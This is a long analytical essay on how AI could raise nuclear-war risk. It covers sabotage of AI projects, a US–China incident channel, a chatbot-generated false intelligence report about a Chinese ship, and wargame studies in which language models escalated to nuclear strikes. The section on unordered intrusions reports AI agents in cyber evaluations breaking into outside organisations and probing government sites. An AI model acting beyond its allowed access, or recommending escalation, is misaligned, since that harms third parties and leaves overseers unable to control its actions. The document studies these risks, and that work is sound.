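Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones, and some Chinese missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Even if an attack on shared equipment were meant to win a conventional battle, it would also weaken the victim's nuclear forces or its ability to see an attack coming.

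In one possible scenario, Chinese officers break into an American cloud company during a Taiwan crisis to slow down an AI project. The company's security staff find the intruders. Because the company also hosts software that American commanders use, officials in Washington conclude that China is preparing to cripple American forces. They respond by disabling a Chinese communications network that they associate with conventional missiles near Taiwan. If China's nuclear forces use the same network, leaders in Beijing may think a disarming strike has begun and have warheads loaded onto missiles as a precaution. American satellites would detect the activity, and both governments would then have reason to fear a nuclear attack, even though each thought its own attack was limited.

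The 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a cyber attack that did enough damage, and Wildeford and Delaney think this could deter China from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements by American generals to defend MAIM. They say that nobody knows exactly which cyber attacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid, so an ambiguous threat can work. The grid's survival is weak support for MAIM, however, because a rival has little to gain from a blackout in peacetime but might gain a great deal by stopping a project that it thought would end its independence.

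Physical strikes would be much more dangerous. Most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which the Modern War Institute at West Point says protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a small conventional strike from long range could cause a false alarm, because early-warning sensors can detect a missile but cannot identify its type of warhead.

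There is also evidence that limited sabotage can stay limited. Horowitz and colleagues note that military accidents have often raised tensions between states without escalating. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game do not face a real risk of nuclear war. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war.

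A secret cyber attack outside a crisis would therefore be unlikely to lead to nuclear war by itself. But sabotage may be most likely during a crisis, when it is most dangerous. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure inside the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. By then both countries' forces would be on alert, and officials would be quick to see any intrusion as part of a larger attack.

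### Separate sites, weaker security or more backups

For those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian systems. An attack on one would then kill fewer people and be harder to mistake for an attack on something else. He also suggests that AI companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can see into a project and interfere with it by computer has less reason to use missiles. But weaker security would also help thieves and make intruders harder to identify, since more groups could have got in.

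Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects able to survive an attack. He also wants better intelligence about foreign AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, so neither country would face a single moment when it must act or lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with measures to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

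Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic. Their objection is strongest against secrecy and bunkers, which make a project harder to observe and leave a worried rival with fewer options short of force. It is weaker against backups and spare capacity, because a government that can restore its AI systems within days has time to investigate an intrusion before responding. That would help prevent accidental war even if Mazarr is wrong about how gradually superintelligence will arrive.

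### Intrusions that no state ordered

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cyber intrusions that nobody had chosen to carry out, whereas discussions of MAIM mostly assume that a government chose to attack. OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff or contractors had set up wrongly. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites. None of these cases is known to have involved a nuclear system.

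In a crisis, leaders might not have time to identify the source of a cyberattack. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August. Both companies could investigate without fearing a war, whereas a president judging a missile warning might have only minutes.

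Suppose an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to American computers, but that would not show whether the US government had ordered it, whether the company had acted on the government's behalf, or whether the agents had exceeded their instructions. The US government might deny involvement without knowing what the agents had done. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. They ask whom a state should punish when it is attacked by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator.

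As with a missile alarm, the answer could depend on how suspicious officials already were. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is:

odds that the rival ordered it, after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the rival ordered the intrusion, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival did not. If the intrusion would leave the same traces either way, the ratio is 1 and the traces give officials no reason to change their estimate. Officials who would put the chance that the rival ordered it at 5% in a quiet month would still put it at 5% after the investigation. If a crisis had already raised their estimate to 60%, it would stay at 60%. A denial would hardly help, because a guilty government would issue one too.

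### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started setting up a way to exchange more useful evidence. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". They seem to mean the same thing, but the different terms could matter if the two governments later disagreed about which incidents they had to report.

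The United States and China were still establishing the channel in November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, cites the official text of his speech and says that each country would use the channel to notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

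It is unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November took place. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent spoke of an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reported that no written statement included it.

A working channel between governments could be valuable after an intrusion that no government ordered. Washington could, for example, warn Beijing about stray agents before Chinese officials found them, and explain how to remove them. A government preparing an attack would rarely give away its access like this. If an innocent government would send such a warning 80% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one-eighth, and Chinese officials who had been 60% sure of American responsibility would become only about 16% sure.

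The channel could also increase suspicion. If both sides expect prompt warnings, silence becomes evidence of guilt. With the same invented figures, an innocent government stays silent 20% of the time and a guilty one 90% of the time, so silence would raise the officials' confidence from 60% to about 87%. Yet an innocent government might be silent only because the company had not discovered what its agents were doing, as was the case at OpenAI for a week in July. The channel therefore depends on AI companies detecting such incidents quickly and telling their governments at once. The text the two governments published in September also does not specify what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report it.

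Deliberate sabotage is harder to address this way, because a state that ordered an attack would have no reason to report it and might falsely blame a runaway AI system. The dialogue could still help if officials used it to explain which attacks they would consider intolerable, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, or to promise to leave each other's nuclear command networks alone.

Russia is not part of the arrangement, although it has far more warheads on high alert than China. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing otherwise. If an American company's agents strayed into a Russian military network during a crisis, Washington could not use the new channel to warn Moscow directly.

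## How AI errors could mislead intelligence analysts and leaders

Two nuclear powers could also come into conflict without any intrusion if an AI system makes a mistake and officials believe it. In September 2026, CNN reported that this had nearly happened between the United States and China.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

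Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells CNN's account, in which an analyst at Special Operations Command had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the government's own tools were mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

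The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The claim no longer looked like a chatbot's answer, even though the evidence for it was as weak as before.

Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. Officials would probably catch the next such error too if a routine check prompted this closer look, but they might not if it depended on one official's hunch.

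The account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, and none of these accounts mentions anyone readying nuclear weapons.

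Commentators disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that it could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive, in *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, calls it a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time, but expects a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident. The second view fits the evidence better. For the boarding to end in nuclear war, China would have had to respond with force, the United States would have had to fight back, and the fighting would have had to threaten one side's nuclear forces before either government could stop it.

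The same kind of error would be more dangerous during a crisis. If, in a confrontation over Taiwan, a chatbot produced a false report that China was loading warheads onto its missiles, American leaders might raise the alert level of their nuclear forces within the hour.

### From a chatbot's answer to a commander's belief

Language models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarises unclassified and publicly available material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, recommended treating such systems like a "crazy, drunk friend", who may have real insights but also makes things up.

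That advice is hard to follow when the answer is plausible. The United States had gone to war over its vow to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so its commanders were looking for things like a secret cargo of nuclear components. People find a false report, like a false missile alarm, more convincing when they already expect bad news.

An officer can test a suspicious claim by checking its provenance, the record of where it came from, but AI can easily erase that record. When a chatbot merges a manifest, a news article and an intercepted message into one paragraph, a reader may be unable to tell which of them supports the conclusion, or whether any of them does. If other analysts repeat the paragraph in their own reports, a commander who sees three reports that agree may think three sources have confirmed the claim, when all three reports rely on the same chatbot answer.

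Hindustan Times reports that parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of similar errors before this one.

AI errors are harder to catch under time pressure. The Modern War Institute argues that a human override at the last stage is the least trustworthy safeguard against an AI system's errors, because decisions at that stage are rushed and often irreversible. Speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want AI, but according to Just Security, an officer who has to act quickly has little chance to allow for the uncertainties and assumptions built into a system's answer.

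The last-minute check worked in the case of the Chinese ship. But a cargo ship is slow, and commanders could have postponed the boarding for a day with little harm, while a president facing a missile warning could not wait that long.

### Experiments on trust in AI

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, can explain why an analyst would pass on a chatbot's mistake. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on 3,132 people, who faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, to separate the effect of having AI from the effect of having good information.

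People with access to AI almost never declined to answer. They were right only about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. The effect was the same whether they had asked for the AI's advice or simply saw it on the screen. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants relied on the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

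The experiments did not involve intelligence work, and AI that was right most of the time would have improved many answers. But in intelligence, "I don't know" is often the right answer. If the analyst had reported that the ship's cargo was unidentified, commanders might have asked for more information before sending aircraft. Intelligence analysts have strong reasons to be accurate, but the last result suggests that such reasons only reduce the problem.

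Labelling AI-written reports may not solve the problem either. In an experiment described by the Ukrainian news site 24tv, Mattea Sim of Georgetown University showed 331 people an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian, followed by an AI's written account of the accident. Only 45% of those who read an account that confidently named the wrong road sign remembered the real one, compared with almost 84% of those who read an accurate account. A clear warning that a machine had written the text did not protect people from the error.

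Research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender" found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results and sometimes follow advice they know to be wrong (Defense One, 2026). Defense One also reports a concern that AI could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to recognise rare exceptions. Analysts need that intuition for nuclear warning because every serious alarm is a rare exception.

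Trained military crews can make the same mistake. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. According to Lawfare, automation bias was a primary cause of the error. The ship's combat system had marked the plane with the icon of an Iranian fighter, and the crew trusted the icon even though other data contradicted it, including the plane's size (a fighter is about half as large as a passenger plane). People were in charge of the decision throughout and did not correct the error, though one case cannot show how often crews make it.

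### Slovic and Lin's argument

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin apply this kind of reasoning to nuclear war in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They argue that present AI systems could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm, perhaps just by amplifying ordinary human weaknesses. They warn that AI could worsen leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

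The last of these dangers arises because more information does not give leaders more time to decide. A president with ten minutes could spend two minutes on each of five reports, but only twelve seconds on each of fifty. In practice, an aide or an AI system would have to summarise the fifty reports, and the president would depend on a summary that nobody had time to check.

Slovic has long studied psychic numbing, a blind spot in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. AI could make this worse if it presented an attack on several cities as one more row in a table of estimated losses. Conflict could also escalate faster if both sides used AI to interpret each other's moves and each felt it had to respond as quickly as the other could.

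In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball similarly expects AI to leave commanders less time for judgement and notes that AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong. The association's earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls for governments to also examine the effects of AI outside nuclear command, including in conventional forces and sensors. The false report about the Chinese ship came from outside nuclear command, so rules about launch procedures would not have applied to it.

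Other specialists think the danger is much smaller. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They thought this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions about nuclear use or gained unauthorised access to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon.

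These views conflict less with Slovic and Lin's than the titles suggest. Safeguards in the command system can stop a machine or a rogue officer from launching a missile, but they would not stop a president who believed a false report from giving a lawful order to launch. An agreement like the one between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI out of launch decisions would not prevent this either, since both leaders could keep to it while reading intelligence that AI had helped to write.

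However, Slovic and Lin describe what could happen, and the ship incident supports only the early steps of their argument. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* treats poor information and AI control of weapons as separate routes to a launch, but leaves open how much risk poor information adds. A leader would normally consult several advisers and more than one source before using nuclear weapons. The danger is greatest when those sources contain the same AI error or when there is no time to compare them.

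### How AI could make warnings more accurate

People and institutions made serious errors of this kind long before chatbots existed. In the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, an AI system that compared incoming messages with radar tracks could have found the launch notice that the Russian radar crews never received. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, such a system could have flagged that the computers were counting 200 missiles while the sensors detected none. Officers worked this out themselves, but a faster answer would have left more time to decide.

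One AI system could also check another's work. In the case of the Chinese ship, a second system could have compared the report with the manifest and checked for evidence that the cargo was nuclear. This would work best if the two systems differed in design and data, since two copies of the same model might make the same mistake.

An American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, shows why armed forces want this kind of help from AI. The investigation blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information, according to a press account summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An AI system that searched every database for mentions of the target might have found the note.

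But *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, cites a Bloomberg investigation that called overreliance on AI a major factor in the same strike, along with outdated intelligence. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to check them. Both explanations can be true. AI can help people find a missed note, but the benefit disappears if commanders also use it to choose targets faster than anyone can check them.

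Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces move in unfamiliar ways, sensors may fail and adversaries try harder to deceive. An AI warning system trained on peacetime data might therefore mistake many harmless changes for threats.

There is also no record of a real large-scale nuclear attack to learn from. Engineers could measure how often an AI warning system raised false alarms in peacetime, but they would have to use simulations to estimate how often it would miss a real attack. This makes it hard to choose how sensitive the system should be, because any setting that reduces false alarms also makes it more likely to miss an attack. A government that feared a surprise attack might accept more false alarms to lower that risk.

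### Could accuracy improve faster than reliance grows?

More capable AI should make fewer mistakes, and The Maritime Executive notes that newer models already invent fewer facts than older ones. But people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so they are less likely to notice when it fails. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a commentary written with the help of several chatbots, describes this pattern in medicine, aviation and the armed forces. In clinical studies, some doctors changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after consulting an automated system.

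A simple calculation can show which effect is larger. If AI helps to write N reports, makes a serious error in a share e of them, and human checks catch a share c of those errors, the expected number of errors that reach decision-makers is:

U = N × e × (1 − c)

The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Reports | Error rate | Errors that checks catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
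| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Better AI, same checks | 1,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Better AI, weaker checks | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Better AI, weaker checks, more reports | 5,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 12.5 |
| Far better AI, no checks, more reports | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.5 |

In the third row, AI makes a quarter as many errors as at the start, yet slightly more errors get through because people check less. Even more get through in the fourth row because the agency produces five times as many reports. But the last row shows that complacency can do only limited damage. If checks catch 90% of errors today, abandoning them would let through ten times the share of errors. AI that made a hundredth or a thousandth as many errors would more than make up for this.

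For routine intelligence, then, greater capability could well be a net benefit in the long run. The case is weaker for a nuclear crisis, because people would learn to trust the system in peacetime and then depend on it in conditions it had rarely or never operated in. If the error rate in the last row rose from 0.01% to 1% in a crisis, and nobody was checking any more, 50 errors would get through. An adversary that had had years to study how the system works might also feed it false information during the crisis.

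An AGI race would make it harder for governments to wait until AI was accurate enough before using it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a plan to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI at every classification level. Ynet attributes the Pentagon's hurry partly to the fear of falling behind China. A government in a race would probably adopt each new system as soon as it performed better on average than the last one, before anyone knew how it performed in a crisis.

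Agencies can check reports more carefully and still save time by using AI, because few reports could lead to an armed clash with a nuclear power. If 20 of the 5,000 could, an agency might require someone who had not seen the AI's conclusion to examine the original evidence for each of those 20 before any forces moved. In the case of the Chinese ship, that person would have read the intelligence on the manifest before the aircraft took off.

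## AI as adviser or decision-maker on nuclear use

A government with accurate intelligence still has to choose a response. AI could recommend one, or make the choice itself if a government allowed it to launch weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, writes that nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, but expects AI to play a growing part in selecting targets, judging how a conflict might escalate and communicating in a crisis.

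### Early experiments

There is no public record of AI advising a government in a nuclear crisis, so researchers study how language models behave in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

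In each simulation, eight copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. They chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The models were told that these actions would have real consequences, and their instructions did not mention a simulation. Each model was run ten times in each of three settings: one with no initial conflict, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

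All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over a full run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral setting, nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions in a run, so this averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per run. For GPT-4-Base the share was about 7%, and one of its explanations for a strike ended "We have it! Let's use it." The contrast with GPT-4 suggests that safety training matters a great deal.

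*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately, simulating teams of advisers. The options ran from diplomacy to invasion, so the results are about escalation in general, not nuclear use.

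GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI-enabled weapon select targets. Payne's summary that the models were significantly more aggressive than people is therefore too simple.

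Other results are more worrying for anyone who wants an AI adviser. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony". Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the team's decisions. A leader who asked such a system for a range of opinions might get the same opinion repeatedly.

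### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne's study used newer models and gave them control of simulated nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by giving the program a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level action a model chose with one up to three steps more severe. The opponent saw the result but did not learn that it was an accident.

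In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because some options above that level are threats, not strikes. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels in its 14 games.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or above | Threat against cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
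| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning or a series of tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned its choice into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Neither side intended a war on that scale, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one accident was enough to cause it.

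Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include signals and threats as well as strikes. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of its games without one. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, but lost all four games that it played against other models without one. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

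One scenario closely resembles a crisis in which fear of surprise attack could cause an accidental war. The models were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Against Gemini, Claude at first held back because its intelligence on the enemy had significant gaps and acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2.

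### What such games can show

The rules of Payne's game explain some of this behaviour. The side that takes the more severe action generally gains territory, so a concession helps the opponent win. The game also counts a war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. A model that is losing as the deadline approaches can therefore launch nuclear weapons on the final turn without facing the later retaliation that would be possible in a real war.

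Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, and that deadline pressure overcame it. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that understood the rules and played to win. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The wording of the scenarios could also matter. In one, the prompt said that the model's country faced destruction and that "all options must be considered".

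Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but nothing real was at stake in his simulation, and people who play war games don't face real destruction either. His study had no human players, so it cannot show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been. It also cannot show that models have become more dangerous since Rivera and colleagues' 2024 study, because the simulated countries in that study could spend their time on trade and diplomacy, whereas Payne's were already in a confrontation.

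The differences between models are more informative, because the models played under the same rules. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The games used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Still, the danger from an AI adviser may depend partly on which system advises the other side. A government could test its own system thoroughly and still not know how a crisis with a rival's system would go.

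Deadlines could also have this effect in an AGI race. A model that recommends restraint in ordinary tests might not do so if officials told it that a rival would gain a permanent lead within weeks.

Simulations could also reduce the risk of war. Lamparth and colleagues note that games with human players are expensive and infrequent, whereas models could play through far more crises and help governments find ways to avoid inadvertent escalation. Even a model that makes bad decisions in a game can be useful for this if it reveals a danger that planners had missed.

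### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command long before language models existed. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. People switched the system on.
2. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
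3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to a person. It may still be active in some form.

Its design protected against some false alarms. A satellite that mistook sunlight for missiles, as in 1983, could not have triggered it, because there would have been no explosion and no loss of contact. But a terrorist bomb in Moscow, or an accident with a Soviet warhead near a command centre, could have met both conditions at once by causing an explosion and cutting the link. The officer in the bunker would then have had to decide whether the country was under attack, perhaps with no one to ask.

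In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further, arguing that the United States needed its own dead hand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described this as a proposal to have AI control nuclear weapons. Perimeter used fixed rules that engineers could examine. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it is harder to see how a machine-learning system reaches its conclusions, and that there is little real data on nuclear war to train one with.

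### Why a state might automate retaliation

A disarming strike could kill a state's leaders and cut its communications, leaving nobody to order the launch of any surviving missiles. Supporters of automation argue that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones make such an attack more likely to succeed by leaving less time to respond. If the state had an automated system, an attacker might conclude that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation.

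An automated retaliation system could make a mistaken launch less likely. A president who believes that retaliation is certain has less reason to fire on warning and can wait to see whether any warheads land. But this benefit depends on the system also waiting for warheads to land. If it launched when sensors reported incoming missiles, it would have the weaknesses of launch on warning without a person who might doubt the alarm. Hackers who wanted to start a war between two other countries could also try to trigger it.

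Even people with no plan to automate nuclear launch might do so under pressure. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher who worked on both 2024 studies, runs a crisis game in which players fear losing control of their nuclear forces. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, some players gave officers at missile sites the authority to launch. In many games, players who expected their command system to collapse wanted to fully automate the launch. They seldom explained how. Nobody could safely build such a system during a crisis, but a government that already had one might be tempted to turn it on.

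Some countries are more tempted than others to automate nuclear decisions. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Geography may be part of the reason. A missile launched from a submarine near Russia could leave its leaders no time to make an informed decision, while American submarines in the open ocean could probably retaliate long after an attack on Washington.

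### Are automated threats more effective?

Perimeter was defensive, but a state could also use automation to get its way in a crisis. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer might be more convincing, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

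They tested the idea with two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. People keep control of the launch in one version, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

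The table shows the effects of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
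| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% for both threats | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. Between 42% and 47% still supported defying him in both versions, perhaps because NATO is committed to defending Estonia and some respondents thought he was bluffing.

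Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that automation would make the threat more believable, and that people would therefore be more willing to give in. The results for MPs do not fit this explanation, because the MPs became more willing to give in without thinking an attack more likely. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Each MP also saw both versions of the threat, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

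*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a wider audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the original paper describes its evidence as somewhat inconsistent. Respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, perhaps by demonstrating the system, and the enemy might still suspect a trick.

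A leader would also have to weigh any advantage against the danger of an accident. Suppose that automation raises the chance that the other side gives in by s, and the chance of an accidental nuclear war by a. If winning the dispute is worth V and nuclear war would cost L, automation pays only if:

s × V > a × L

For illustration, s can be set at nine percentage points, the figure from the MPs, although a change in their opinions is not the same as a change in what a government does. If nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good, automation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than 0.09 percentage points. If war would be only ten times as bad, the limit rises to 0.9 points. Leaders are therefore most tempted to automate when they think everything is at stake, as some might in a race to AGI, or when they trust the machine too much.

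### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not provide for inspections. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Britain and France have also made some form of public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. This is a serious gap because Russia has a very large arsenal and experience with Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz do not mention commitments by India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a person or a machine would order it.

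Promises like these are hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether the software in a command bunker requires a person's approval. A government could also keep its promise in peacetime but turn on an automated system in a crisis, when it most feared losing its leaders. An agreed rule could still make it diplomatically harder for a state to use automation as a threat, because the state would have to tell its rivals about the system.

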